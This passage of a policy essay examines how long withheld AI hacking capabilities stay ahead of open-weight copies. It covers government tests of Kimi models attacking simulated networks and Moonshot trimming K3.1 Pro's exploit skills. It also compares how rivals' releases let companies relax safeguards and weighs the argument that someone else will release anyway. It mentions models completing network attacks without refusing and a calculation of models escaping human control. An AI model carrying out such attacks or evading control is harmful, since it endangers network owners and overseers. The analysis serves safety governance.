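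The percentages somewhat overstate how good a copy Kimi K3 was, because ExploitBench gives marks for partial progress, such as making the browser crash. Taking full control earns the most marks, and *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 never did so.

| Test | GLM-5.2 (June, open) | Kimi K3 (July, open) | Leading US models (average) |
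|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Flaws that gave full control | Not stated | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Average progress through the main network | 11 of 32 steps | 17 of 32 steps | 28.5 of 32 steps |

Kimi K3 finished the main network once in ten attempts. One success in ten is a poor basis for estimating a rate, but if the true rate is 10 percent, an attacker who made ten attempts would have about a 65 percent chance of succeeding at least once. The simulated network also had no defenders who might notice the failed attempts. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once somebody had given it a way in.

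The agencies turned off the US models' safeguards to see what the models could do. Kimi K3's safeguards were on but did not stop it from helping. With safeguards on, the US models would have refused much of the work, so a comparison of what the public could use would have shown a narrower gap. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* confirms that Moonshot published the weights afterwards.

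Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found a similar pattern. Irregular judged Kimi K3 substantially more reliable in long operations than earlier open-weight models, but in some runs it did relevant research on flaws without reaching a confirmed result. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggested that Moonshot might have distilled Claude's answers on general subjects and programming but few on hacking. If so, withholding the hacking ability also kept it from being copied, but nobody has shown that this happened.

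### Moonshot trims Kimi K3.1 Pro

Three months later Moonshot itself withheld part of a capability. It launched Kimi K3.1 Pro as a service in late October, and its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* promised the weights by 4 November. Before publishing them, the company had tried to reduce the model's skill at hacking.

During development, Moonshot noticed that the model was getting steadily better at exploiting software flaws. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) explains that the company traced this to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in its reinforcement learning. Moonshot removed both from the version it meant to publish and kept the ordinary programming tasks. It then compared the two versions on its own test, which gives a model three attempts to take control of a program through a recently disclosed flaw. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking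 skills* (Constantin, 2026) lists the scores.

| Model | Flaws exploited on Moonshot's test |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts (unpublished) | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash (open) | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as published | 81.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |

The cuts doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5 to 19 percent of tasks. The published model was still far better than Kimi K3, which suggests that much of the skill came from general programming ability. Since anyone can retrain an open-weight model, a determined group could also try to put the missing material back.

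In a statement quoted in AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026), Moonshot said it did not want its published weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". It said K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. It also argued that open models help defenders, especially organisations with old software that nobody else examines.

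The DeepSeek score makes this decision unusual. Moonshot knew from its own test that DeepSeek's open model outperformed the version it was about to publish, and it could have cited that as a reason to leave the skills in. The cuts moved K3.1 Pro from above DeepSeek's model to below it. A criminal who wanted the best open model for this one task would choose DeepSeek's, so the cuts may not have kept much from criminals, but they did keep Moonshot from making a more capable model available to everyone, at least on this test.

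Other pressures may have contributed. The US government had accused Moonshot of copying American models, and China had proposed export controls on some AI hacking tools a week before the launch. Moonshot must have removed the training data well before that proposal, though the company may have expected it.

### Level with Mythos 5

In December AISI compared the published version of Kimi K3.1 Pro with Claude Mythos 5 on new simulated networks with stronger security. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (AISI, 2026) reports that the two did about equally well on three of the networks and that neither completed the hardest one. It calls K3.1 Pro the first open-weight model to reach this level. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the testers had disabled Mythos 5's safeguards and used K3.1 Pro as released. K3.1 Pro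 refused no requests, and a successful attack cost about $42.

So anyone with the hardware could now run a model that matched, on this kind of task, what Anthropic had offered only to vetted partners in June. AISI found that the gap between open and closed models had broadly stayed within its July estimate of four to seven months.

Moonshot's principle and AISI's result are consistent, but they use different baselines. K3.1 Pro could do no more than the best closed models, but it could probably do more than the models attackers could already download and use unmonitored, at least in attacks on whole networks. Moonshot's test covered only exploiting single flaws, so DeepSeek's higher score there does not show that its model would do equally well on AISI's networks.

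### What the months of restriction gained

How long the head start lasted depends on which model counts as a copy. A public model came close to Mythos Preview on some tests after three weeks. Anthropic's researchers judged in September, after five months, that comparable open-weight models had arrived, and K3.1 Pro's weights were released in November, after seven months. The five- and seven-month figures are more relevant for building attacks, where Mythos Preview had the clearest lead. In late July, Kimi K3, the strongest open-weight model in AISI and CAISI's comparison, still could not complete any attacks on ExploitBench.

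Defenders did a lot of work in that time. Epoch found that 21 large organisations recorded serious flaws at a rate 142 percent above the 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May, and expected the count to grow as more records became public. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, reported that the newest models, including OpenAI's, had done a year's worth of testing in under three weeks.

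The restriction does not account for all of this. Project Glasswing combined a better model with a large subsidy, and Anthropic could have paid for the same searches while selling the model to everybody. Epoch thought the extra spending might explain much of the rise, and that older models might have found many of the same flaws if somebody had paid to run them as widely. The restriction's own contribution was to keep Mythos Preview from attackers while the defenders were working.

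The value of the head start therefore lies in attacks that did not happen, which nobody can count, so the evidence for it is indirect. Epoch judged that if such abilities had been widely available, defenders would have had to install patches much faster to prevent a big increase in successful attacks. This is plausible, given how quickly Mythos Preview could turn a published flaw into an attack. But the number of flaws that companies recorded does not show how many customers had installed the patches by the autumn, when open-weight models could also turn published flaws into attacks. The head start only postponed the danger for machines that were still unpatched in November.

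Closed models had improved further by then. Kovacs (2026) reports in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra beat the most difficult network AISI had built. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind closed ones, a model that can beat that network will be available to download in the first half of 2027.

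## What company safety policies allow when a rival releases first

Several AI companies have written down in advance what they may do if a rival releases a dangerous model with weaker safeguards. These rules are part of their safety frameworks, which list dangerous capabilities and promise safeguards for any model that has them. Most of the rules concern lowering safeguards, which can involve more than releasing a withheld model. A company could use one to loosen the filters on a model it already sells, vet customers less strictly, or spend less on protecting the weights from theft. A company that releases a withheld model with strong new safeguards, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, doesn't need such a rule.

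In October 2025, Williams and colleagues counted thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks. At least six of them (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) explicitly or implicitly compared their own models' risks with those of competitors' models. Anthropic, Google and Meta published new versions of their frameworks in 2026.

The table compares the rules in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), along with an older rule that Anthropic dropped in February 2026.

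| Policy | What triggers the rule | Proof required | What the company may relax | What it must disclose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A rival's model has a "High" or "Critical" capability without comparable safeguards | Rigorous confirmation, and an assessment that overall risk would not meaningfully rise | Safeguards for that capability, but they must stay stronger than the rival's | The change, and information showing that its safeguards are still stronger |
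| Anthropic, until February 2026 | A rival has passed a danger threshold, or soon will, without equivalent safeguards | None specified | Its required safeguards | The overall risk from AI, including its own |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Industry-wide risk is high, and Anthropic goes ahead partly because its own share is small | An analysis of competitors' models and safeguards | No stated permission to lower existing safeguards, but it need not adopt the strictest ones alone | That analysis, its role in the decision, the benefits, and its efforts to bring about regulation |
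| Google, April 2026 | A similarly capable public model has weaker safeguards | None specified | Safeguards against misuse, and security for the weights | Nothing in the rule itself |

### OpenAI's exception and its conditions

OpenAI added its exception in April 2025. It covers only the most serious dangers the company tracks, including biological weapons, hacking and AI that improves itself. A model with High capability would significantly increase an existing danger, and one with Critical capability could create an unprecedented one.

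OpenAI wrote in its public summary that it might adjust its requirements if another developer "releases" a high-risk system. The framework itself is broader and covers developing or releasing one, so an unreleased model in a rival's laboratory could in principle count. But OpenAI would find it hard to rigorously confirm anything about a model it could not test, and even harder to argue that criminals could already use it.

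To avoid a race to the bottom, OpenAI promises to stay more protective than the rival, but it does not say by how much. If a rival's filters stopped 10 percent of dangerous requests and OpenAI's stopped 95 percent, OpenAI could weaken its filters to 11 percent and still keep that promise. Only its other promise, not to raise overall risk meaningfully, could rule this out, and the framework doesn't define "meaningfully".

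Another passage in the framework lets OpenAI take rivals' models into account without rigorous confirmation or a public acknowledgement. Before a release, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group decides whether the planned safeguards are good enough. It considers, among other things, the risk that other companies' models already pose, and it judges those companies' safeguards by whatever evidence is public. OpenAI could therefore decide, partly because of a rival, that modest safeguards were sufficient, and never invoke the exception. The company does promise to publish its reasoning for major releases, so outsiders might still learn that the rival had influenced the decision.

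The exception drew criticism as soon as OpenAI published it (Fortune, 2025), and it may not survive in its present form. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was revising the framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published the same day, cited a security incident involving Hugging Face and early evidence that the company's upcoming model Astra might have Critical hacking ability. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was the company's first model at that level, but still linked to the April 2025 framework.

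### Anthropic reverses its rule

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". Its example was a clearly bad actor developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and even then Anthropic would consult governments first. In October 2024 it replaced this exception with the much broader rule in the table. Anthropic reasoned that it would add little risk if a rival was already creating a serious one. If it lowered its safeguards, it would have to press the US government to regulate.

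Anthropic dropped the broader rule when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company had previously promised strong future safeguards but could lower them if competitors did not have similar ones. It now promises less, and will adopt the stronger safeguards only if competitors do or if it has a clear lead. For example, Anthropic recommends that the whole industry adopt security that could stop a hostile state from stealing a model's weights, but it does not promise to meet that standard alone.

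The version of July 2026 contains three commitments that depend on competitors:

- If Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close to one, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.
- If every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will at least match their efforts to reduce risk, and will delay its own models until it does.
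- If a competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at a similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything.

A model counts as "highly capable" only if it can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has roughly doubled in speed, probably because AI is doing the research.

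The first commitment is the current rule that bears most directly on when a developer may stop withholding a capability. It lasts only until Anthropic believes it has lost its significant lead. A rival could therefore end Anthropic's duty to delay by building a comparable model, even one with poor safeguards. The second commitment would then apply if the rival's safeguards were good. Otherwise, neither commitment would apply, and Anthropic would have to rely on its other promises and its own judgement. Anthropic says it may still choose to pause in situations the three commitments don't cover.

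Anthropic could not have used any of this to determine when to end the restriction on Mythos Preview, because the policy has no threshold for hacking. Its thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, AI systems that might sabotage the organisations using them, and the automation of research.

In exchange for the weaker promises, Anthropic has committed to more disclosure. It publishes a risk report every three to six months. If Anthropic finds that the industry as a whole is imposing a high risk, and justifies going ahead partly because its own share of that risk is small, the report must explain how its models and safeguards compare with competitors' and how much this affected the decision. When this argument plays a major role, the chief executive cannot approve the report without the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body within the company.

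Williams and Freund were rather negative about the rewrite at first but became more positive as they studied it. They pointed out that Anthropic had not lowered any existing safeguard. They also thought that a company would never attract as much attention by reporting an unacceptable risk as by stopping work because of one. Anthropic still writes most of the evidence about itself, and Williams and Freund feared that other companies would copy the weaker promises without the reports.

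### Google counts rivals among several factors

Google considers rivals' releases as part of its ordinary risk assessment. It first checks whether a model has reached a dangerous capability level. For misuse, it measures this against a world without generative AI, so a rival's release cannot change the result. Google then decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, taking rivals' models into account. If other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, Google reasons that its own release probably adds little risk. It weighs this alongside the strength of its safeguards, the scale of the release and the history of similar misuse.

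Google's policy allows it to protect model weights no better than other companies protect comparable models, whereas OpenAI promises stronger protection than the rival's. If every company protected its models badly, Google could do the same and still comply with this part of its policy.

Google is more cautious about AI that speeds up AI research. It does not list rivals' models among the factors for deciding whether such a model has adequate safeguards in use, although rivals' models still affect how well Google must protect the weights.

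It is hard to say how much of this changed after October 2025. Williams and colleagues quoted two passages from the September 2025 version of Google's policy, and both remain in the April 2026 version. In one, Google observes that some safeguards benefit society much less unless the whole industry adopts them. In the other, it allows lower security when public models with similar abilities have weaker protection. In the February 2025 version, Google went further and warned that its adoption of its own rules might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It removed that warning in September 2025.

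### When the comparison is part of the definition

In the frameworks they published in February 2025, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon defined a dangerous model partly by comparing it with existing tools. They therefore needed no separate exception for cases where a rival releases first.

Meta's definition of its top risk level was the most permissive. A model reached that level only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, meaning that the catastrophe "would not occur without this particular model". Read strictly, this could mean that if two companies had built equally dangerous models, neither model qualified. Meta also applied the framework only to models more advanced than any in existence, so a model that only equalled a rival's could be exempt.

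Meta changed both definitions in April 2026. The main test in its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* is now whether a model would "substantially contribute" to a catastrophe, meaning that it need only be a material factor. Two equally dangerous models can both meet that test. The framework also now covers any model trained with a very large amount of computing power, regardless of what rivals have built. The old phrase still appears in one part of the definition of the top risk level.

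Although more models now count as dangerous, Meta relaxed its restrictions on those at the two highest risk levels. The instructions for these models had been "Stop" and "Do not release". Meta may now develop or release them if it has tested safeguards that reduce the risk to a moderate level.

Rivals' models can still affect Meta's measurements. In some studies, Meta compares people who use its model with a control group who have textbooks, the internet and existing AI models. Suppose 5 percent of novices complete a dangerous task with books and the internet, 20 percent when they also have a rival's model, and 21 percent with Meta's new model. The measured gain from Meta's model would be one percentage point, although it would be 16 points if the control group had no AI. Elsewhere in the framework, Meta compares its hacking scenarios with a world without advanced AI, and it doesn't specify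 which comparison should be decisive.

Microsoft's February 2025 framework expressly counts open-weight models among the tools already available. Under Amazon's framework, from the same month, the test is whether a model gives material help beyond "other publicly available research or existing tools, such as internet search". Williams and colleagues thought "existing tools" might include other companies' models, but Amazon does not say so.

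These definitions make a rival's influence harder to see. OpenAI would have to announce that it was using its exception, but a company that builds the comparison into its definition can conclude that its model was never dangerous enough to need the safeguards, leaving it nothing to announce. Comparisons with rivals can also matter without an exception. When OpenAI released gpt-oss, it took other open-weight models into account, but it had already found that gpt-oss was below the High level, so there were no required safeguards to lower.

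### Why companies want this freedom

OpenAI and Anthropic gave the fullest justifications for their rules in 2025. Both argued from marginal risk, saying that strict safeguards protect few people once a rival offers the same capability without them. Such safeguards also hinder legitimate work. Fable 5's strengthened filters, for example, blocked more harmless programming requests. A refusal can hinder a security researcher but barely affect a criminal who can download a comparable model. Williams and colleagues accepted that this reasoning is intuitively sensible.

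Google's point about industry-wide adoption is most convincing for theft of model weights. Suppose three companies hold equally capable models and one of them makes its weights impossible to steal. A foreign intelligence service can still steal the weights from either of the other two. The careful company has paid for most of the security and protected its own property, but it has made the public hardly any safer.

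In 2026 Anthropic added the broader argument that if careful developers stopped to improve their safeguards while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do useful safety research. In July it wrote that this situation had "not yet arisen" but was likely enough to prepare for. The prediction is hard to test, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in it because the company makes its money by releasing models.

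Anthropic's old promises required expensive safeguards, or even a pause, once a model passed certain thresholds. This also gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had passed one. Williams and Freund described three options. Anthropic could keep the promises and pause, which it believed would leave it behind less careful rivals. It could keep them and use the exception, which would tempt it to call every increase in risk small. Or it could drop them, explain why, and publish more about the risks. Williams and Freund preferred the last option, partly because they had never expected Anthropic to pause.

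Cost may be another motive, since safeguards take time and money. None of the frameworks mentions competitive disadvantage as a reason, but Williams and colleagues suspected that companies had it in mind. They added that a reputation for safety can also attract customers and staff.

### What a company would have to prove

To justify lowering its safeguards, a company would have to show that the rival's model is dangerous enough, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that matching them would not meaningfully raise the total risk. Williams and colleagues found that the frameworks did not explain how companies would show any of this.

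Companies struggle to judge what even their own models can do. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stronger protections without having determined whether the model needed them. To judge a rival's model, it might have to rely on published test scores, which can be incomplete, hard to compare or exaggerated. If it overestimates the rival's model, it may lower its own safeguards in response to a danger that does not exist.

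The rival's safeguards are even harder to assess. Companies keep many of them secret for commercial or security reasons, and an outsider who tests the model sees only some of their effects. Two companies may also use different methods that work equally well. Williams and colleagues doubted that companies had rigorous ways to measure how well their own safeguards worked, let alone anyone else's. A company that wants to release is likely to overrate its own safeguards and underrate its rival's, and both mistakes make lowering its own seem more justified.

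If the three findings are independent, a company that is 80 percent sure of each can be only about 51 percent sure that all three are true (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512).

The rules are easier to apply in response to an open-weight release than to a closed one, because the first two findings are much easier to make. Anyone can test the model, and safeguards that depend on the developer's servers do not work on a downloaded copy. AISI did not need Moonshot's help to discover that Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of its requests.

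The third finding is difficult in either case. Many attackers do not follow test results, and may keep using a famous model without realising that an obscure rival would help them more. Others may struggle to switch, because moving from a hosted service to an open-weight model can require hardware and technical skill. If the famous model's developer lowers its safeguards, these attackers get help they would not otherwise have found. Attackers may also gain by using both models.

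### Accidents and loss of control

One company's safeguards may achieve little against attackers, who can choose the least protected model. Safeguards against accidents are still useful, because a rival's accidents don't make the company's own model any safer. Williams and colleagues remarked that an airline could hardly persuade a regulator to relax its safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers.

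The same applies when a chatbot gives dangerous health advice or encourages a suicidal user. Suppose weak safeguards lead to one serious injury a year for every 100,000 users. A rival with 5 million users would cause 50 injuries a year. If a company with 500 million users adopted the same safeguards, it would cause 5,000 more, even though the rival's model was already public.

This objection is stronger against the general idea that a developer may copy a rival's standards than against OpenAI's exception, which covers only the categories of severe harm that OpenAI tracks. Those categories do not include ordinary bad advice, so the exception would not let OpenAI relax its protections for suicidal users.

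The exception does cover AI that improves itself, and here Williams and colleagues had a stronger argument. Suppose each model has an independent 1 percent chance of escaping human control. With two models, the chance that at least one escapes is 1.99 percent, and with ten it is about 9.6 percent. The real figure could be higher, because escaped models might exchange code or make each other's behaviour worse. A rival's recklessness is therefore a poor reason to relax safeguards against loss of control.

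### What the law adds

Most of these rules are voluntary, and the companies can rewrite them. In Europe, according to Williams and colleagues, the AI Act's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI appears to let a company compare its model with open models when deciding how well to protect it against theft. They found it less clear whether a company could use the same reasoning for safety measures such as filters and refusals.

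Williams and Freund note that company frameworks served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European rules. Some companies now keep separate documents for their legal duties. OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May to meet the requirements of California's law and the European Code. The framework contains no exception for rivals' releases. It defines one level of biological danger by comparison with the tools available in 2021, so a competitor's release today cannot make OpenAI's model look less dangerous on that measure. But it also lists market analyses and experience with other deployed models among the company's sources for judging risk, so rivals' models could still affect the result.

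OpenAI still uses its Preparedness Framework, including the exception for rival releases, alongside the legal document. It says the legal document meets baseline requirements and the older framework sometimes goes further. On that reading, the exception could free OpenAI from its voluntary promises but not from its legal duties.

A company that lowers its safeguards may also be easier to sue. Adopting them showed that it recognised the danger, so it can hardly tell a court that the harm was unforeseeable. It also might not escape liability by arguing that a rival's model would have harmed the victim anyway. Williams and colleagues compare this to a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two would have been enough to cause the disease. Each mine's owner can truthfully say that its own precautions would not have saved the worker, yet courts in some jurisdictions would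 hold all five liable. Courts could likewise hold several companies liable if their image generators contributed to sexual images of one person.

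## The argument that someone else will release it anyway

The replaceability argument is that releasing something is acceptable because someone else would release it anyway. It is an old defence, used for example by a mine owner who says that a worker would have fallen ill anyway. By 2023, Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies much of modern AI, regretted that work. He consoled himself with "the normal excuse: If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have", according to Fortune (2023).

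For a withheld AI capability, the argument has five steps:

1. Other developers will soon release a comparable capability.
2. Their release will bring about the harm that this one would.
3. So this release adds little or no harm.
4. Withholding has costs.
5. An act that adds little harm and brings a real benefit is permissible.

People can accept that someone else will release a capability without concluding that withholding it is pointless. Eric Zelikman defended OpenAI's caution over GPT-2 in The Gradient, even though he expected an equivalent to be online within a few months. He favoured withholding the model partly because the delay gave lawmakers some chance to respond. Anthropic also predicted, on the day it announced the restriction on Mythos Preview, that copies would appear.

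### A forecast is weaker than a release

Once a rival has released a comparable model, anyone can check how good it is and who can get it, but until then the developer can only forecast. Suppose a release now would lead to 100 break-ins, spread evenly over the next year, and the developer is 80 percent sure that a rival will otherwise release an equivalent during the year, on average halfway through. If the developer withholds its model, the expected number of break-ins is 0.8 × 50 = 40. Releasing it therefore adds an expected 60 break-ins, even though someone else would probably have released an equivalent anyway.

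The people most confident that a model will be copied are often those who want to publish the copy. EleutherAI was building an open model in the style of GPT-3 when its co-founder Connor Leahy told VentureBeat that the spread of such models would "not be meaningfully derailed whether we release a model or not". EleutherAI also cited OpenAI's estimate that it was at most six months ahead of replications. But Cottier found that the first successful, deliberate replication of GPT-3 took two years. EleutherAI's largest model, from early 2022, had 20 billion parameters, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion.

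Several well-funded groups had built very large models by 2021, and EleutherAI could fairly cite them. But these examples supported the forecast less than they seemed to, because a model kept on a company's own servers does not do the harm that a published one would.

Developers that want to withhold a model have an incentive to overestimate how long others will take to replicate it. A company selling access to a unique product would also like customers to believe that its rivals are far behind. The most useful forecasts of replication give a date and reasons that others can check, as Jeremy Howard's did for GPT-2.

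A forecast that someone else will release a capability also isn't justified merely by coming true. In *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm*, Christensen distinguishes the claim that a sale *did not* make a difference from the claim that it *will not*, which arms dealers tend to conflate. He imagines a seller whose evidence suggests that nobody else is offering the same weapons. The seller goes ahead, but others were in fact offering them all along. The sale made no difference, but the seller had strong reasons not to make it. A developer that publishes a dangerous model without checking what competitors are doing is in the same position if a rival happens to publish one a week later.

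### Causing a harm, hastening it and enlarging it

A release can cause a harm that would otherwise never have happened, hasten one that would have come later, or worsen one that would have been smaller. A developer that knows someone else will release the same capability can deny causing the harm, but its release may still make the harm happen sooner or make it worse.

Releasing a capability sooner can add victims, even if a rival would release it later anyway. Suppose a new hacking tool leads to 10 break-ins a month until companies have a defence against it, and a rival will certainly release an equivalent in four months.

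| When the defence is ready | Break-ins if the developer releases now | Break-ins if it waits for the rival |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months from now | 120 | 80 |
| 12 months after the first public release | 120 | 120 |

If the defence will be ready on a fixed date, releasing now adds 40 break-ins even though a copy is certain. If defenders start work only when the tool becomes public, releasing now makes the same year of exposure begin earlier. Advocates of release often assume that nobody prepares for a danger until it arrives, and they are sometimes right, as the banks that still accepted voiceprints in 2025 showed. But a developer can get defenders started without giving attackers anything, by warning the defenders or offering them early access.

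Releasing a model can still increase the harm after a rival has released a similar one, unless attackers already know about the rival's model, can easily switch to it and gain nothing from using both.

EleutherAI went further, arguing that more than 99 percent of the damage from GPT-3's release was done as soon as OpenAI published its paper, because the paper showed how simple such a model was to build. "The only secret was that it was possible," it wrote. The 99 percent was a guess, and a replication took two years, which counts against it.

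EleutherAI also guessed that the most dangerous 1 percent of people would do more than 99 percent of the damage, and thought it futile to try to keep the technology from them. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, focused on a different group, the people who can apply published research but could not have produced it. These people gain the most from publication. The paper places them in a "Goldilocks zone" between hostile governments, which may be able to make a discovery themselves, and people with no skill, who can't use a research paper.

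Published weights and easy tools extend that zone to people with less and less skill. EleutherAI's guess now looks wrong for some kinds of misuse, because the people who asked Grok for millions of sexualised images were largely ordinary users of X.

### What arms sellers have to show

Arms exporters have long used the replaceability argument, for example to defend sales to apartheid South Africa. In 2014 police in Hong Kong used British-made tear gas on pro-democracy protesters. Philip Hammond, then Britain's foreign secretary, called this "a rather immaterial point", because the police could buy the gas from the United States.

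Christensen presumes the opposite. Governments buy weapons to affect other people, and they usually choose a supplier because it is cheaper or better. A seller should therefore assume that its sale makes a difference until it has checked what other suppliers are offering, in what quantity, when and at what price. Britain could not always have done this, because some of its export licences set no limit on quantity and required no record of value, so the government did not know how much it had allowed firms to sell. Developers that publish model weights know even less, since they can count downloads but not the copies people make afterwards.

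In *Weapons, Security, & Oppression*, Christensen explained how one more seller can make things worse even if a regime would get weapons anyway. Competition may lower prices, so the regime can afford more. The new seller may have better weapons. And a country that sells to the regime gives up its chance to persuade others not to.

All of this can happen in AI. A second open-weight model may run on cheaper hardware than the first, or be better at one dangerous task even if its overall scores are similar. A developer that has just released such a model is also in a weak position to ask its rivals to hold back.

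Some defenders of arms sales go further and argue that it is better for an oppressive regime to buy from a liberal democracy than from Russia or China. A careful AI company could similarly argue that it is better for people to use its model than a reckless rival's, but the comparison is misleading. If Britain wins an arms contract, another country may lose it, but releasing a new model doesn't remove the rival's from the internet, so attackers can use both. The company's argument works better for casual users, some of whom will settle for a popular service with good safeguards and never look for another.

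Christensen mainly objects that a sale gives the regime's victims reason to conclude that the seller does not care what happens to them. He calls the resulting injury an "expressed harm". A second country that also sells weapons adds to this harm, even if the regime ends up with the same number of guns. A woman might feel something similar on learning that a respected company now offers nudifying tools that only obscure websites had offered before. For a capability like finding software flaws, the expressed harm is probably minor compared with the break-ins that could result.

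### The case for release

Withholding a model can harm research, because outside researchers learn much less from a model they can reach only through its developer's service. EleutherAI argued that researchers need the model itself to study how it works internally, and that small public models are no substitute because some abilities appear only in large ones. It wanted researchers to do this work before models became truly dangerous. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI wrote in a statement to the US Senate that the group's founders felt withholding GPT-3 had stifled research on the technology's limitations and biases.

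Defenders need access too. A developer that invites selected partners will mostly choose organisations it has heard of, and may overlook the volunteer who maintains a small but widely used program. The public also learns from using a technology. People became wary of photographs partly because Photoshop was so common, and even Zelikman agreed that people can't counter a technology unless they know what it can do.

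Perhaps the strongest reason for release is that withholding concentrates power. A company that withholds a model can still use it and decides who else may. Governments can often build their own, as Howard pointed out about GPT-2, so withholding mainly affects people with fewer resources, including those who might hold the powerful to account. One of EleutherAI's aims is to ensure that people outside a handful of companies can study these models.

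Restricted access, as in Project Glasswing, can provide some of these benefits at lower risk. But the developer chooses its own examiners and can stop inviting the ones who embarrass it. An independent body could choose them instead, which would address that problem without making the model public.

Replaceability also weakens the case for release. MacAskill (2014), in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, imagines a charity worker who saves ten lives a week in a job that many others want. If she turned it down, her replacement might save nine, so her taking the job adds only one life a week. A developer that discounts the harm of a release because a copy is coming must discount the benefits in the same way, since researchers and small companies will be able to download the copy too.

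The existence of a copy need not reduce the harms and benefits of release equally. The developer's model might be much better than the copy at repairing software but only slightly better at attacking it, but the developer has to show this. Shevlane and Dafoe doubted that openness would help security as much in AI as it does in ordinary software, where programmers can often repair a flaw within weeks and send the fix to users automatically.

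Despite these benefits, EleutherAI would have withheld a model of unprecedented size, such as one with a quadrillion parameters, because nobody could know what it might do. GPT-3 had already been in use without a catastrophe, so the group based its argument for release on experience as well as on its forecast that others would build the same thing.

### George and the chemical weapons laboratory

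Philosophers have argued for half a century about whether it is permissible to do something harmful when refusing would make no difference. Jonathan Glover's 1975 essay "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (published in Polish as Glover, 2003) discusses a scientist who takes a job developing chemical weapons. The scientist admits that it would be better if the country did no such research, but says, correctly, that someone else will do it if he refuses. Glover pointed out that a hired killer or a concentration camp guard could say the same. Most people would not take the excuse seriously from them, but consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, have difficulty refuting it.

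Glover defended consequentialism, so he looked for results that the scientist had overlooked. The scientist might do useful research elsewhere that his replacement might not have done. His refusal could make colleagues think less of weapons work, and he could campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. If he took the job meaning to work slowly, he would have to deceive people every day, and the habit might spread to the rest of his life.

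Glover conceded that these considerations would not always be enough. An obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects might do more good by taking the job. A leading AI company has more influence than such a scientist. For example, when OpenAI withheld GPT-2, Hugging Face and AI21 Labs followed its release schedule.

In 1973, the philosopher Bernard Williams made the case for taking a job in weapons research as strong as he could. In his example, George is a chemist in poor health with small children, and his wife is exhausted from supporting the family. An older colleague can get him a job in a chemical and biological weapons laboratory. George opposes such weapons, but if he refuses, the job will go to someone who will pursue the research with more enthusiasm. By accepting, George would help his family and slow the research.

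A consequentialist should tell George to take the job, but Bernard Williams thought this was the wrong answer. In his view, people have a special responsibility for their own actions that they don't have for other people's. George has built part of his life around opposing these weapons. If he must drop that commitment whenever other people's plans change the calculation, his actions no longer come from his own convictions. Williams called this an attack on George's integrity.

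Glover answered that when people refuse to do harm themselves, others may suffer as a result. He also thought that people confuse judging an act with judging a person's character. Someone can admire a man who can't bring himself to do harm and still think he made the wrong decision.

Bernard Williams did not treat integrity as an absolute bar either. In his other example, soldiers are about to shoot twenty captives but will free nineteen if a visitor named Jim shoots one. Williams thought the consequentialist was probably right that Jim should do it. The stakes matter, and most AI releases are not the only way to save anything close to nineteen lives.

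The appeal to integrity applies better to people than to companies. An engineer who joined a company to make AI safer is in much the same position as George if her manager tells her to prepare a release she considers dangerous. A company has no conscience to protect, but it may have made promises about safety that its staff and customers relied on, and the release would break those promises even if a rival had released first.

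Even philosophers who accept replaceability set limits to it. MacAskill defends taking a well-paid job at a petrochemical company to give money away, as long as whoever would otherwise have the job would cause as much pollution. He does not extend this to what he calls reprehensible careers, such as contract killing. Publishing a general language model is more like taking the petrochemical job, because most people will use the model for ordinary purposes, but that defence does not cover a tool made for undressing strangers in photographs.

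### Harms that people do together

Kagan (2011) described cases that trouble consequentialists, in which serious harm results if enough people act in a certain way, but no individual's act appears to make a difference.

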